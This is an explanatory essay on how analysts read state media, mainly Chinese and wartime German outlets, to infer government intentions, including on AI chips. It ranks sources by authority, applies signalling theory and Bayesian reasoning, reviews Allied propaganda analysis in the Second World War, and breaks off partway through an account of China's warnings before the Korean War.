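# How to Read Rival Governments' State Media on AI Strategy

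## What official media can reveal, and why it can mislead

State media are the newspapers, news agencies, broadcasters and social media accounts that a government or ruling party owns or directs. Where leaders argue in private and publish only what they have settled, outsiders often have little else to go on, so foreign governments have long employed people to read these outlets closely. The practice took its modern form in the Second World War, when Allied analysts studied Nazi radio and press. They and their successors later applied it to the Soviet Union and China. It has been called propaganda analysis, Kremlinology and, less often, Pekingology. It is a form of content analysis, meaning systematic inference from the wording, frequency, placement or omission of themes in texts. Analysts now also use it to study artificial intelligence, because governments discuss advanced chips, AI models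 and their rivals' intentions in the same outlets.

Alice Miller's *Valedictory* (2018) explains the reasoning behind the method, which she applied to China throughout her career, much of it in the US government. It takes three premises from Alexander George, who studied the method's wartime use: the leadership uses the media as an instrument of policy, coordinates what they publish with its goals, and controls their content from the centre. If these premises hold, an important article results from a political decision, and a reader can infer the decision from the article. The article's origin is certain, unlike that of rumours from Beijing or Moscow, and even a false article is evidence about the leadership that chose to print it.

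The weak point is the step from the decision to its purpose, since several purposes can lead to the same words.

### One statement, several explanations

In an invented example, a state outlet in one country publishes this about an AI chip made in another: "The X9 may contain hidden tracking functions. It is not safe, and our companies should not buy it."

The buyer's government may be using its state media to criticize the X9 as a bargaining tactic. Perhaps the X9 is a weakened version of a better chip that the seller's government refuses to export. By appearing not to need the X9, the buyer's government improves its chances of getting the better chip, a lower price, or relief from an unrelated tariff. If so, the safety complaint should fade once the terms improve, whether or not anyone has altered the chip.

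The statement may also stem mainly from a dispute within the government. A regulator in charge of data security and a ministry in charge of building data centres want different things from the X9, and if the regulator publishes its case first, the ministry will find it harder to approve imports. If that is the explanation, domestic outlets close to the ministry should either stay silent or praise the new data centres a week later without mentioning tracking.

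Engineers may also have found a security problem in the chip, or may fear that they couldn't detect one. A security concern in the strict sense is a danger that the speaker believes in and would act on even without an audience. If the concern is of this kind, military and government networks would probably drop the chip quietly, perhaps before the article appeared, and keep it out even after a trade deal.

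The article may also be meant to persuade the government's own companies to buy domestic chips. Those chips are slower and harder to program, so an appeal to safety would work better than an appeal to sacrifice. Or the article may be deception, in which officials know the X9 is harmless and want the rival to believe they have stopped relying on it while they buy it through third countries. Deception requires a lie, whereas officials who are bargaining could be making the most of a real defect.

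These motives can coexist, and in a large government they usually do. A regulator may believe in the defect, trade negotiators may choose the day of publication, and a domestic chipmaker may have lobbied for the article and profit from it. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study of how Beijing warns before it uses force, found that Beijing addresses audiences at home and abroad in the same warnings, both to deter the adversary and to justify war in advance in case deterrence fails. It is therefore often more useful to ask which motive would sustain the policy if the others disappeared than to look for one true motive. For the ban on the X9, an analyst could ask whether it would outlast a trade deal or a change of leadership at the regulator.

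The dispute over Nvidia's chips in 2025 and 2026 raised this question, and at least for China, both concern and internal disagreement are plausible explanations. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects criticism of the country's AI drive from inside the establishment. The chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet and data security regulator, thought large models were overhyped. The Ministry of State Security warned that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, spoke of existential risks. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province ought to be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Most of this criticism was not aimed at foreign negotiators. It does not explain why a particular article about a particular chip appeared, but it makes it hard to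 dismiss every Chinese alarm about AI as posturing.

### Who is speaking

An analyst has to establish whose statement it is before asking why it appeared. Godwin and Miller rank official Chinese statements in three parallel hierarchies. Among leaders, provincial Party chiefs rank lowest, followed by ministers, then Politburo members, with the general secretary, president and premier at the top. Diplomatic statements rise in authority from an answer at a Foreign Ministry briefing to a spokesperson's statement, a ministry statement and finally a government statement. The third hierarchy covers the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. Its editorials outrank its "commentator articles", and most of the rest of the paper does not officially represent the regime's views.

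The border crisis with Vietnam shows the ladders in use. The *People's Daily* first commented at an authoritative level on 4 September 1978 and moved up to an editorial on 10 November. On 25 December another editorial, "Our Forbearance Is Limited", told Hanoi not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. Chinese troops attacked on 17 February 1979. The language hardened as the rank of the commentary rose, but Godwin and Miller insist that readers should watch the rank rather than the language, because minor commentators use the same menacing stock phrases all the time.

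In rough order of authority, a reader of Chinese statements on AI will meet these formats most often:

| Format | Whose position it carries | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by the general secretary | The leadership | Versions in the foreign press lack Beijing's vetting |
| Party document, such as a congress report | The leadership as a body | Slow to change, and worded to suit many offices |
| *People's Daily* editorial or commentator article | The Central Committee | Other articles in the paper rank far lower |
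| *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal | The journal's editors, when they write in its name | A signed article may carry only its author's view |
| Ministry spokesperson | The ministry | Formal statements outrank answers to questions |
| Xinhua, the state news agency | The leadership, when it transmits official texts | Its own commentary has no special standing |
| *Global Times* | Its editors | It has to sell copies |
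| Social media account of a state broadcaster | The broadcaster, possibly someone above it | No settled rank |

Party documents carry so much authority because of how the Party drafts them. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes a congress report as the work of a committee that takes in several thousand suggestions over a year. A spokesperson's answer carries much less authority. In April 2013 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson told reporters that the islands China disputes with Japan "of course" pertained to its core interests, the term Beijing keeps for matters such as Taiwan. Swaine's *Chinese Views Regarding the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands Dispute* (2013) notes that the official transcript replaced this remark with less direct wording. Anyone who quoted only the spoken remark would have overstated the position the ministry was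 willing to put in writing.

*Qiushi* needs similar care because it belongs to the Central Committee but also publishes articles by academics under their own names. In July 2025, Li Tao, a dean at Beijing Normal University, used it to argue that the state should put employment first as AI displaces workers. Publication in the journal makes his view respectable, but it doesn't make it policy.

Foreign journalists often quote the *Global Times* because it is vivid and has an English edition. The publisher of the *People's Daily* owns it, but Miller told Swaine that it is a commercial vehicle and does not represent the parent paper. Market pressure affected much of the Chinese press after the state cut its subsidies in the 1980s, but according to Miller it had little effect on the institutional newspapers and broadcast news.

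The newest format, commentary accounts that state broadcasters run on social media, is harder to rank. One example is China Central Television's Yuyuan Tantian. The published rankings date from 2013 and don't include such accounts. Their logic would place Yuyuan Tantian low, since it doesn't speak for any organ of the Party or the government. But China Central Television works under close political control and has less need than the *Global Times* to attract buyers. It is safer to treat a post as a possible trial balloon and see whether a ministry or the *People's Daily* takes up the same line.

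### Pen names and set phrases

Some of the most quoted bylines in the *People's Daily* are invented names. Zhong Sheng, which means "bell tone", appears on commentaries about foreign affairs. China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) explains the name as a pun on "China" and "voice", while Swaine reads it as "the voice of the Central", meaning the Party centre. Ren Zhongping is short for "*People's Daily* important commentary". Such bylines are a mild form of esoteric communication, public wording that insiders understand and outsiders tend to miss.

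Pen names can show which office is behind an article. Tsai and Kao (2013), in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, matched more than twenty writing teams to their offices. Zhong Zuwen writes for the Party's Organization Department, which manages appointments; Zhong Xuanli for the theory bureau of the Propaganda Department; and Qiu Shi for the editors of *Qiushi*. The teams work slowly. A former propaganda chief in Shenzhen listed six stages between outline and publication, and one prize-winning article took two years and fourteen rounds of editing, so a surprising word in such an article is unlikely to be a slip. Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, conclude that the names they studied represent the views of the organ above the writers, though with less authority than the newspaper's main formats.

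Specialists disagree about how much less. Swaine sorts Chinese sources into three tiers and places Zhong Sheng and similar bylines in the middle one, as "quasi-authoritative", because they convey an important organisation's view without formally committing the organisation to it. Godwin and Miller use the same label for articles by an "observer" or a "special commentator". Tsai and Kao, however, rank the special commentator above the paper's ordinary commentators, and suspect that the office behind the byline may rank higher than the Propaganda Department. Swaine also counts editorials in the army's newspaper as authoritative, while Godwin and Miller place them at least one step from the core. Analysts can reliably use these schemes to tell a *People's Daily* editorial from a *Global Times* column, but not to support an argument that depends on a small difference in rank.

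A byline doesn't show the motive either. The Lowy Institute's *Behind the Zhong Sheng pseudonym* finds the same writer defending red lines on sovereignty and describing young Americans as potential "ambassadors of friendship". In May 2016 the *People's Daily* ran a long essay on economic policy by "An Authoritative Person". Although the byline claimed great authority, the essay set off a controversy among observers of the leadership, according to *"Core" Leaders, "Authoritative Persons," and Reform Pushback*.

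Pen names sometimes expose a quarrel. In October 2010 the *People's Daily* published four articles in a row under the name Zheng Qingyuan, a pun on an idiom about going to the root of a problem. They attacked Western-style political reform just when Premier Wen Jiabao was calling for reform. A scholar at a government think tank told Tsai and Kao that Hu Jintao, then general secretary, had organised the team behind the articles himself because he could not rebuke his premier in public. The articles are clear enough evidence of a dispute, but the account of Hu's part in it rests on a single interview.

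Silence can also be evidence. Wang explains that Chinese leaders settle on set phrases, called *tifa*, in internal papers, then release them for officials to repeat word for word as a show of loyalty. When officials don't repeat a phrase, someone may be resisting it. Deng Xiaoping's formula that peace and development were the theme of the times dates from 1978, but leaders kept disputing it, and it did not appear in a congress report until 1987. Wang dismisses the cruder method of counting words. Analysts made much of "security" occurring 91 times in the 2022 congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. The word alone is not a set phrase, and a Party newspaper had complained in 2012 that such counts lead people to misjudge what matters.

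### Signals, indices and the price of talk

After identifying a message, analysts still have to decide whether to believe it. Theorists of international politics and economics have studied this problem for half a century.

Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), divided what states say and do into signals and indices. A signal's meaning is set by convention, so an honest government and a lying one can both send it. An index carries some evidence in itself because the observer believes the actor could not easily fake it. The article about the X9 is a signal. A power contract for a data centre that can run only on the X9 is an index, and it suggests the opposite. The distinction depends on what the actor knows, because officials who learn that foreigners are watching power contracts can start to arrange them for show. The distinction also explains why analysts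 are so interested when a slogan fails to spread, since the officials who leave it out are thinking of their superiors and hardly ever of foreign readers.

Most of what state media publish is cheap talk, a term for statements a speaker can make without penalty, whether true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform a listener when the two sides' interests partly align, and their standard example shows how much. Applied to a chip, the example treats its danger as a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An official knows the number, but a buyer does not. The buyer wants to match caution to the danger, while the official wants the buyer to be slightly more cautious than that, by an amount *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the buyer's level of caution and the level that side wants.

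Exact reports would not stay credible, because the official would add a little to the true figure, the buyer would learn to subtract it, and the official would add more. The official can still send a rough message. When *b* is 0.1, they can do no better than two words, "low" for dangers under 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The buyer responds with a caution at the midpoint of each range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An official who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, and so gains nothing by switching words. In general, the border between the two words lies at 0.5 − 2*b*, so it falls as interests diverge. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no border remains and the buyer learns nothing.

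So an article that informs one reader can be useless to another. A domestic data centre operator shares most of the regulator's interest in not being spied on, while a foreign trade negotiator shares much less of it. But the negotiator can see what the regulator tells the operator, and Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker who would lie to one audience in private can be kept honest by the presence of a second. For example, a government that exaggerates the risk of spying through a chip to impress Washington also frightens its own engineers away from hardware they may need.

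In the 1990s, James Fearon studied cases where interests diverge too far for talk to help. A speaker can then be believed only by doing something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do. One way is to sink costs, which means accepting a loss now that can't be recovered whatever happens later, as a government does if it scraps X9s it has already bought. Another is to tie one's hands so that backing down will hurt, as when a leader makes a public vow that domestic rivals can later use against the leader. The ladders of authority therefore also indicate how firmly a statement commits the government. A *Global Times* column binds nobody, but a general secretary who has called a chip dangerous will find it embarrassing to approve its import.

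However, a government's willingness to accept losses from a policy doesn't reveal why it adopted the policy. A ban on the X9 that slows a country's own AI companies shows that the government is not bluffing about doing without the chip, but the government could fear espionage or want to give its own chipmakers a protected market.

### Weighing a statement

Bayes' rule puts the matter in one line:

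posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two explanations before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the main motive behind the X9 article is either security concern or bargaining posture, and that an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3 on concern, a probability of 25 percent. If a government with a real concern and a government that was bargaining would each publish such an article with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The odds remain 1 to 3, so the analyst has learned nothing about the motive from the article. A fiercer article would not help if both governments were equally likely to publish that too.

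Now suppose the seller's government offers better terms and the ban stays in place. Suppose also that this outcome had a probability of 0.8 if the ban reflects concern and 0.2 if it is a bargaining move, a ratio of 4. Keeping the ban after the offer then raises the odds of concern from 1:3 to 4:3, or a probability of about 57 percent.

If ten state newspapers carry the same warning because one office sent down the phrase, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Counting them as ten is an especially tempting mistake with state media, and an analyst who multiplies ten ratios together in the formula will soon reach near certainty without good reason.

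The prior deserves as much suspicion as the ratio. Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton complained in ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* (2017) that most readings of Chinese elite politics rely on assumptions that hide gaps in the information, and an unstated prior is one such assumption. The usual remedy is a base rate, meaning how often statements of a given kind have led to action. Godwin and Miller name nine episodes since 1950 in which Beijing used its ladder of warnings. China went on to use force in four: Korea, India, the Soviet border and Vietnam in 1979. It stopped short of force in the other five, the American war in Vietnam and four crises over Taiwan, though it fired missiles into the sea near the island in 1995 and 1996. The base rate is therefore 44 percent overall and zero out of four for Taiwan, and both figures leave out minor warnings that led to nothing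 and that nobody wrote up. Two careful analysts could start from different figures and disagree before reading the new article. The record for official statements about AI is far shorter, and there is no agreement yet on which older cases are comparable.

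## Allied analysis of Nazi radio and press

During the Second World War, American analysts used German broadcasts, and little else, to infer what the Nazi leadership feared, expected and planned. After the war one of them, Alexander George, whose premises Miller later borrowed, checked their inferences against captured German records. The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo on the history of the craft, reports that he found 81 percent of them correct. Whether this result should encourage analysts of Chinese or Russian media today depends on how the wartime analysts reasoned and what George was able to check.

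### The monitoring service

France had monitored German radio systematically since 1935, and the BBC had a team of linguists at work by the summer of 1939. The United States left the job to newspapers, networks and universities until 1941. Princeton's Listening Center, which opened in November 1939, was apparently the first American project to study what foreign broadcasters were trying to achieve as well as what they said.

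*Foreign Broadcast Information Service History* (Roop 1969), the CIA's official account, traces the US government's own monitoring effort to a conversation between the secretary of state and President Roosevelt in late 1940. The work went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated American radio, because no other agency had the engineers and receiving stations. On 25 February 1941, Roosevelt allotted $150,000 for the new Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service. The service hired Harold Graves from Princeton as its senior administrator. In May, Graves wrote that foreign propagandists' methods and objectives "for the most part do not appear on the surface". The service looked for analysts with doctorates in social psychology or political science, and by October it had twelve analysts.

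The service released its first analytic report on 6 December 1941. According to *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* (Mercado, 2001), the report warned that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The report was far from forecasting the attack, but the analysts had already noticed the absence of something that past practice had led them to expect, a kind of clue they would rely on for the rest of the war.

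Hans Speier, a German émigré who had studied war propaganda at the New School in New York, became head of the German section. From January 1943 the section wrote a weekly intelligence report on Nazi propaganda. It used transcripts of German shortwave programmes for foreigners and weekly summaries of German domestic programmes, which monitors in London compiled under a partnership with the BBC. Analysts could therefore compare what the regime told its own people with what it told foreigners. Speier also required them to distinguish levels of authority in commentary, which is also the basis for the rankings of Chinese sources. According to the CIA memo, he traced his approach to a 1941 essay by the philosopher Leo Strauss on how to read between the lines of texts written under repression.

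### Reasoning backwards from a broadcast

In 1944 Graves had to explain this kind of analysis to Congress. He asked the members to imagine a boy who comes home from a fight. When his parents ask who won, the boy says his opponent didn't fight fair, and they know he lost. Graves said that German stories about enemy atrocities might likewise mean the war was going badly for Germany.

According to the 1988 memo, the comparison is flawed because everyone in the room knew about small boys, but few knew what German radio usually did after a defeat. To persuade them, Graves would have needed earlier cases in which atrocity stories had drawn attention away from lost battles. The analyst has to use years of files to build up the knowledge that makes the inference seem obvious, and then show that knowledge to the reader.

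George later set out the reasoning as a chain. Leaders face a situation, estimate how serious it is, form expectations about what will happen next and settle on a policy. Propagandists then choose a goal that serves the policy and a technique that serves the goal, which together shape the broadcast. The analyst works backward from the broadcast. A burst of atrocity stories suggests that the propagandists want to stiffen resistance. They may want that because the leaders expect bad news from the front, and the leaders may expect bad news because they have decided on a retreat.

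Each step can go wrong. If three steps are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 percent of the time. An inference about what a propagandist wants is therefore usually safer than one about what the leader will do, even when both come from the same broadcast, because it takes fewer steps.

George called one shortcut the direct method. It skips the middle of the chain and relies on a regular link between a feature of the text and an event. The 1988 memo has a later example. In 1971 the Chinese Foreign Ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in Chinese airspace. None of the previous 495, going back to 1958, had led to retaliation, so an analyst could expect none this time without needing a theory of Chinese policy.

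The direct method is quick and easy to check, but it doesn't explain why the leadership's habits hold or warn when they are about to change. George's indirect method goes through the middle of the chain. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Krippendorff's *An Examination of Content Analysis* (1967), that it "requires logic-of-the-situation reasoning." The analyst asks why leaders in this position, with these worries, would want this audience to hear this now. That requires knowing a good deal about the governing group, the propagandist's standing in it and the people he is trying to influence. The indirect method is the relevant one for separating bargaining from fear, because the two motives differ only further up the chain.

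### Counting words and noticing changes

When he started at Princeton, Graves had no idea how to begin analysing foreign propaganda until someone told him that scientists classify and quantify. His analysts started counting, but soon found that they could see patterns and draw inferences without it. At the FCC, the psychologist Jerome Bruner and colleagues built an elaborate coding system, which the service dropped. Harold Lasswell, the best-known advocate of measurement, ran a parallel project at the Library of Congress. He influenced some of the analysts, but they found that his methods simplified too much and took too long for a weekly deadline. There was also a lot to count, with German shortwave stations broadcasting 53 hours of programmes a day to foreign countries by January 1943, according to *German Radio Propaganda in the Soviet Union* (Butsavage, 2012).

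Academic researchers, by contrast, emphasised counting. Franzosi's *Content Analysis* shows that by 1952, when the first general textbook appeared, definitions of the term included quantification. In the early 1940s the US government asked Lasswell whether certain outlets in the United States were really foreign propaganda channels, and federal courts accepted his counts as evidence. According to Krippendorff, Lasswell found that favourable references to the Soviet Union in *Moscow News* outnumbered unfavourable ones by more than 600 to 1, while unfavourable references to other countries outnumbered favourable ones by 5 to 1. The German news agency Transocean made 23 statements that agreed with Nazi themes for each one that did not. When Lasswell compared its reports with those in the *New York Times* on sample days, 58 percent of the material Transocean had added favoured foreign propaganda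 aims.

Counting suited the courts because they were asking about a steady bias. Each article adds a little evidence but none settles the matter, and a defence lawyer can repeat the count. The FCC analysts usually wanted to know whether something in Berlin had changed that week, and a total can obscure the answer.

A single change in propaganda can be more informative than thousands of words, but only if the usual pattern is regular enough to make the change surprising. Suppose German radio mentioned a theme five times a day from July through September, apart from a ten-day silence in August and a seven-day silence in September. The quarter's total would be 375 mentions instead of 460, a drop of a little under a fifth. It would be more useful to know that the theme disappeared twice, and on which days. Ten days of silence would hardly ever happen by chance with a theme this frequent. But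 a theme that came up at random once every five days on average would be missing from about one in seven ten-day stretches, so an analyst could infer almost nothing from its absence.

George called clues of this kind "dichotomous attributes", meaning that a symbol or theme is either present or absent. The term irritated the reviewer who assessed his 1959 book in the CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*. The reviewer called the book scholarly and imaginative but complained that George left some terms undefined or explained them only many pages later, and doubted that every reader would get past the introduction. More seriously, the reviewer objected that George made too much of the analysts' success without numbers, when George himself considered their failure to use quantitative procedures for certain aspects of the material a deficiency. The sensible question was how to combine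 quantitative and non-quantitative methods for a particular intelligence problem.

The reviewer was right about that, because analysts who rely on noticing can mistake chance for meaning. An analyst who follows a hundred themes, each with a one percent chance of lapsing at random in a given week, will see about one meaningless silence a week and may build a theory on it. Counting at least leaves a record that others can check. The 1988 memo reports that conclusions that seemed obvious to analysts often failed to persuade the officials who read them, and attributes this to assumptions the analysts had left unstated. The wartime objection that counting took too much labour is also weaker now that computers can classify whole newspapers.

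The dispute continued as analysts turned from Germany to the Soviet Union. *Content Analysis for Intelligence Purposes*, Pool's (1960) review of George's book, cited two earlier studies of Soviet politics, one on how Politburo members portrayed Stalin and one on Khrushchev's rise.

### The promised revenge weapon

The British made the best-known inference of the war. In June 1943, when Allied bombers were wrecking German cities and Germany had no apparent way to respond, Nazi propagandists began to promise a new weapon of reprisal. The promise clearly served a purpose at home, since people being bombed want to hear that the enemy will suffer too, but it was harder to tell whether the weapon existed. Time's *The Enemy*, a wartime report, describes London newspapers putting one of Goebbels's threats of retaliation on their front pages while the *Daily Herald* and the *Sunday Express* dismissed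 it as pure propaganda.

In November 1943, a British analyst concluded that Germany's promised weapon was real. George describes the case in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), and Krippendorff reprints his account at length. The analyst started from a rule that had held on many earlier occasions: German propagandists did not deliberately deceive the German people about increases in German power. They lied about many other things, and lied freely to foreigners, but they avoided this lie because Germans would soon find out whether a promised weapon had come, and morale would suffer if it had not.

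Goebbels could have made an empty threat to London without harming himself, but he had also made the promise to bombed German cities, which in effect committed him to keeping it. The analyst could therefore take it as evidence of a capability without believing that Goebbels was honest.

The analyst also used Goebbels's habits to estimate when the weapon was due. Goebbels avoided making an important promise too long before he expected to keep it, because people who are kept waiting become resentful. The analyst put the longest interval Goebbels would allow at about three months, so promises that began in June implied that the leadership expected to use the weapon by about September. When nothing had fallen on England well into the autumn, the analyst concluded that the weapon was late and that the delay had surprised the people who made the promise, rather than that they had been bluffing.

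He then tried to date the surprise. German propaganda had stopped mentioning reprisal by new weapons for ten days from 19 August, and again for seven days from 11 September. He looked for other events that could explain the gaps and found none. Each time the theme returned, it was weaker and vaguer about when the weapon would come. He inferred that something had gone wrong with the preparations just before each gap.

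Officials told him about the bombing raids only after that. On 17 August the Royal Air Force had attacked the secret weapons station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, two days before the first gap. On 7 and 8 September Allied aircraft had bombed suspected launching sites between Boulogne and Calais, three days before the second. His dates helped to confirm that the targets were important, which was not yet certain, and that the raids had done damage.

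The vaguer wording is an underrated part of this argument, because a silence after a raid has several possible causes. Officials might have ordered it while they looked for a leak, or to avoid drawing more bombers. In either case, they could have repeated the old promises just as firmly once the scare was over. A delay better explains why the promises returned without a clear date.

The first V-1 flying bombs fell on London in June 1944, a week after the Normandy landings, so the central claim was right. The explanation for the delay holds up less well, because the Peenemünde raid hit the V-2 rocket development works and left the neighbouring airfield, where the Luftwaffe tested the V-1, almost untouched. German propaganda mentioned retaliation only in general terms, so an analyst relying on it alone could not tell which programme had been delayed, or even that there were two.

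Early in 1943, agents' reports and secretly recorded conversations between German prisoners had already persuaded the authorities in London that a long-range weapon was coming. The documentary archive GHDI (German History in Documents and Information) also notes that the Allies knew of the rocket projects, though only vaguely. The propaganda analyst added independent support for the belief that a weapon was coming, and a rough measure of what the bombers had achieved. This was useful, but a smaller feat than the one described in most retellings. The FCC analysts did less well than the British with the weapon propaganda.

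The estimate of Goebbels's character remained accurate for longer than the timetable. In July 1944, Goebbels wrote about the V-1 attacks in *The Question of Revenge*, an article for the weekly *Das Reich* (Goebbels, 1944). The archive that translated the article describes it as optimistic but sees signs of worry that Germans might expect too much of the weapon. Even with the V-1 in use, he was still guarding against the disappointment his promises could cause.

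### The landing in North Africa

On 8 November 1942, American and British troops landed in Morocco and Algeria. In the months beforehand, the Allies had good reason to want to know whether the Germans expected them there. The FCC section specialised in German expectations, but it failed on this question. Its analysts kept searching German output for attitudes to a second front across the English Channel or in northern Europe. According to the CIA reviewer, nobody had briefed them to look for German concern about North Africa, which left them worse off than the British.

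This failure is more instructive than a simple misreading, because an analyst can reason soundly at every step and still reach a useless answer. German propagandists said a lot about a landing in western Europe, especially after the disastrous Allied raid on Dieppe in August, and a careful reader could learn much from that material about German fears for the French coast. But Bayes' rule compares only the explanations the analyst has thought of, so if North Africa is not among them, no broadcast can raise its estimated probability.

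Telling more analysts about the planned invasion of North Africa would have put one of the year's most closely guarded secrets at greater risk. Analysts who knew the target might also have started to find hints of it in every programme about French colonies. Allied commanders could instead have asked about a dozen regions, including the real target, without giving much away. A tally of place names might have helped too. The method is crude, but it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which place will matter, so an analyst who was thinking about Norway could still have seen a rise in mentions of Morocco.

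In the North Africa case, analysts were inferring what Germany expected others to do. George described a different difficulty in predicting Germany's own next attack. Leaders usually prepare their public for a major action, which reveals their plans, but they may skip this step to preserve surprise. Calm media coverage is therefore consistent with either no plans or very secret ones. The reviewer added that policy makers can also use inferences made after an action has begun, when they need to know how far the other side means to go. These inferences are easier to draw from public statements, because by then the leaders have to explain their actions.

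### How far to trust the 81 percent

George's book reconstructs 20 case studies, including the two above, on German expectations of a second front in 1942 and a possible German offensive against Russia in 1943. The 81 percent figure comes from the broader comparison of the FCC's inferences with German records. The reviewer notes that it covers only the inferences George could score, not all the inferences the analysts made.

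The section's real accuracy could have been far from 81 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it drew 100 inferences and George could check 60 of them against the records. At 81 percent, about 49 of those were right. Accuracy across all 100 would then be anywhere from 49 percent, if the other 40 were all wrong, to 89 percent, if they were all right. The true figure was probably well inside that range, but the records did not survive at random. Doob, in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, describes one of the main sources, a typescript of nearly 6,800 pages that Goebbels had apparently dictated as a diary. It runs from January 1942 to December 1943, with many gaps. Inferences about what Goebbels wanted from a campaign in 1943 were therefore easier to score than those about Hitler's military plans in 1944, and they also require the fewest steps of reasoning from the propaganda itself.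 A far fuller copy of the diary surfaced in a Moscow archive in 1992, too late for George to use.

The 1988 memo does not repeat how many scored inferences lie behind the percentage, so readers cannot judge its precision from the memo alone. If 17 of 21 inferences were right, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 92 percent, but if 81 of 100 were right, it narrows to between 72 and 87 percent. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the inferences as independent. The same few people drew them from the same broadcasts, and one mistaken idea about German strategy could have spoiled several at once.

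George had also worked in the section he was grading. Many wartime reports set out their evidence and reasoning, which limited his discretion somewhat, but he still had to decide whether a loosely worded inference matched a line in a diary, and he knew how the war had ended. The figure would be more convincing if two people who had never worked for the FCC had scored the inferences without seeing each other's marks.

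The accuracy percentage alone also doesn't show how difficult the judgments were. An analyst who reported every week of 1943 that Berlin was worried about bombing would have had an excellent record. To assess the section's skill, we would need to know how often a well-informed newspaper reader would have guessed correctly. The section's skill was modest if such a reader could have got 75 percent right, but remarkable if the reader would have managed only 40 percent.

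Propaganda analysts' accuracy is harder to judge because access to other intelligence can inflate it and isolation can reduce it. Analysts who have seen secret reports may read the answer into the propaganda, and their agreement with those reports then proves little. The British weapon inference is stronger evidence partly because the analyst fixed his dates before anyone told him about the raids, although rumours of a rocket gun were going round London. The North African case shows how too much isolation can hurt the analysis. The 1988 memo says that analysts who used propaganda alone often drew better conclusions from the media than colleagues who could see every source, but its author came from the propaganda side and gave no count of cases.

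Even if the 81 percent score is fair, it covers only one propaganda system during one war. The inference about the weapon assumed that Goebbels feared breaking promises and controlled what Germans heard, but his control was less complete than the analysts assumed. Butsavage describes several competing offices. The foreign ministry and the army had their own propaganda branches, and inside Goebbels's ministry his rival was Otto Dietrich, the press chief, who was nominally his subordinate but held the same party rank and briefed Hitler every day. A change in the propaganda line might reflect a new policy or only that Dietrich had won a dispute. Yet Butsavage, who read thousands of intercepted broadcasts to the occupied Soviet Union, found their message remarkably consistent despite these rivalries. The assumption of central control was rough, but accurate enough for German radio most of the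 time.

The rule of November 1943 was safer to apply then than later, because leaders have much less reason to worry about today's promises once they no longer expect to be in power next year. In the last winter of the war, Nazi propaganda still held out hope of miracle weapons, but none arrived that could have saved the regime. An analyst who applied the rule in February 1945 would have prepared for a danger that did not exist.

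Peaceful change can upset a routine just as much. In 1956, as Khrushchev loosened the Soviet press, some of the FCC analysts' successors wondered whether they would soon be out of work. One of them recalled that close, systematic reading mattered more under the new conditions. The same doubt returned under Gorbachev in the late 1980s, when odd articles became so common in the Soviet press that they no longer signalled a change of policy. The 1988 memo proposed working out from scratch what rules, if any, Soviet editors were now following.

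## China's warnings before it entered the Korean War

American officials reading Chinese statements in the summer of 1950 had almost nothing to compare them with, unlike analysts of German radio, who had years of earlier broadcasts. The People's Republic was less than a year old, and Washington had no diplomats there. In October, most of these officials thought Beijing was bluffing when it threatened to fight in Korea. By the end of December, Chinese troops had pushed the American-led army out of North Korea.

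The war had begun on 25 June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel, which divided them. The United Nations sent a force under the American general Douglas MacArthur, but by August the North Koreans had pushed it back to a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. If MacArthur broke out and went north, he would be heading for the Yalu River, North Korea's border with China.

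### From August to the Yalu

In July 1950 Chinese newspapers denounced the United States but did not commit China to anything in Korea. Allen Whiting of the RAND Corporation, whose *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) was the first major study of the warnings, concluded that this changed in late August. On 20 August Zhou Enlai, the premier and foreign minister, cabled the United Nations that the Chinese people had to concern themselves with any settlement in a neighbouring country. Within a week the magazine *World Culture* wrote that defending North Korea meant defending China.

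Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, used American archives to trace what information officials in Washington received and when. The National Security Council hardly mentioned Chinese intervention in its papers in early July but called it a "strong" possibility by late August. On 5 September James Wilkinson, the consul general in Hong Kong, reported a warning from Zhou that China would fight outside its own territory if UN forces approached the Yalu. Three days later the CIA told President Truman that China had 210,000 soldiers in Manchuria, next to Korea, and could intervene if it chose. Wilkinson was skeptical, and on 12 September he suggested that any troops there had been "planted for U.S. consumption".

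MacArthur landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon on 15 September, and the North Korean army collapsed. Informants whom military intelligence considered reliable then reported that the Chinese were clearing civilians from the Manchurian side of the Yalu to hide military activity. On 27 September Washington learned that General Nie Rongzhen, the Chinese chief of staff, had promised to resist American provocations. The same day, Truman authorised MacArthur to cross the 38th parallel, provided that neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened or seemed likely to.

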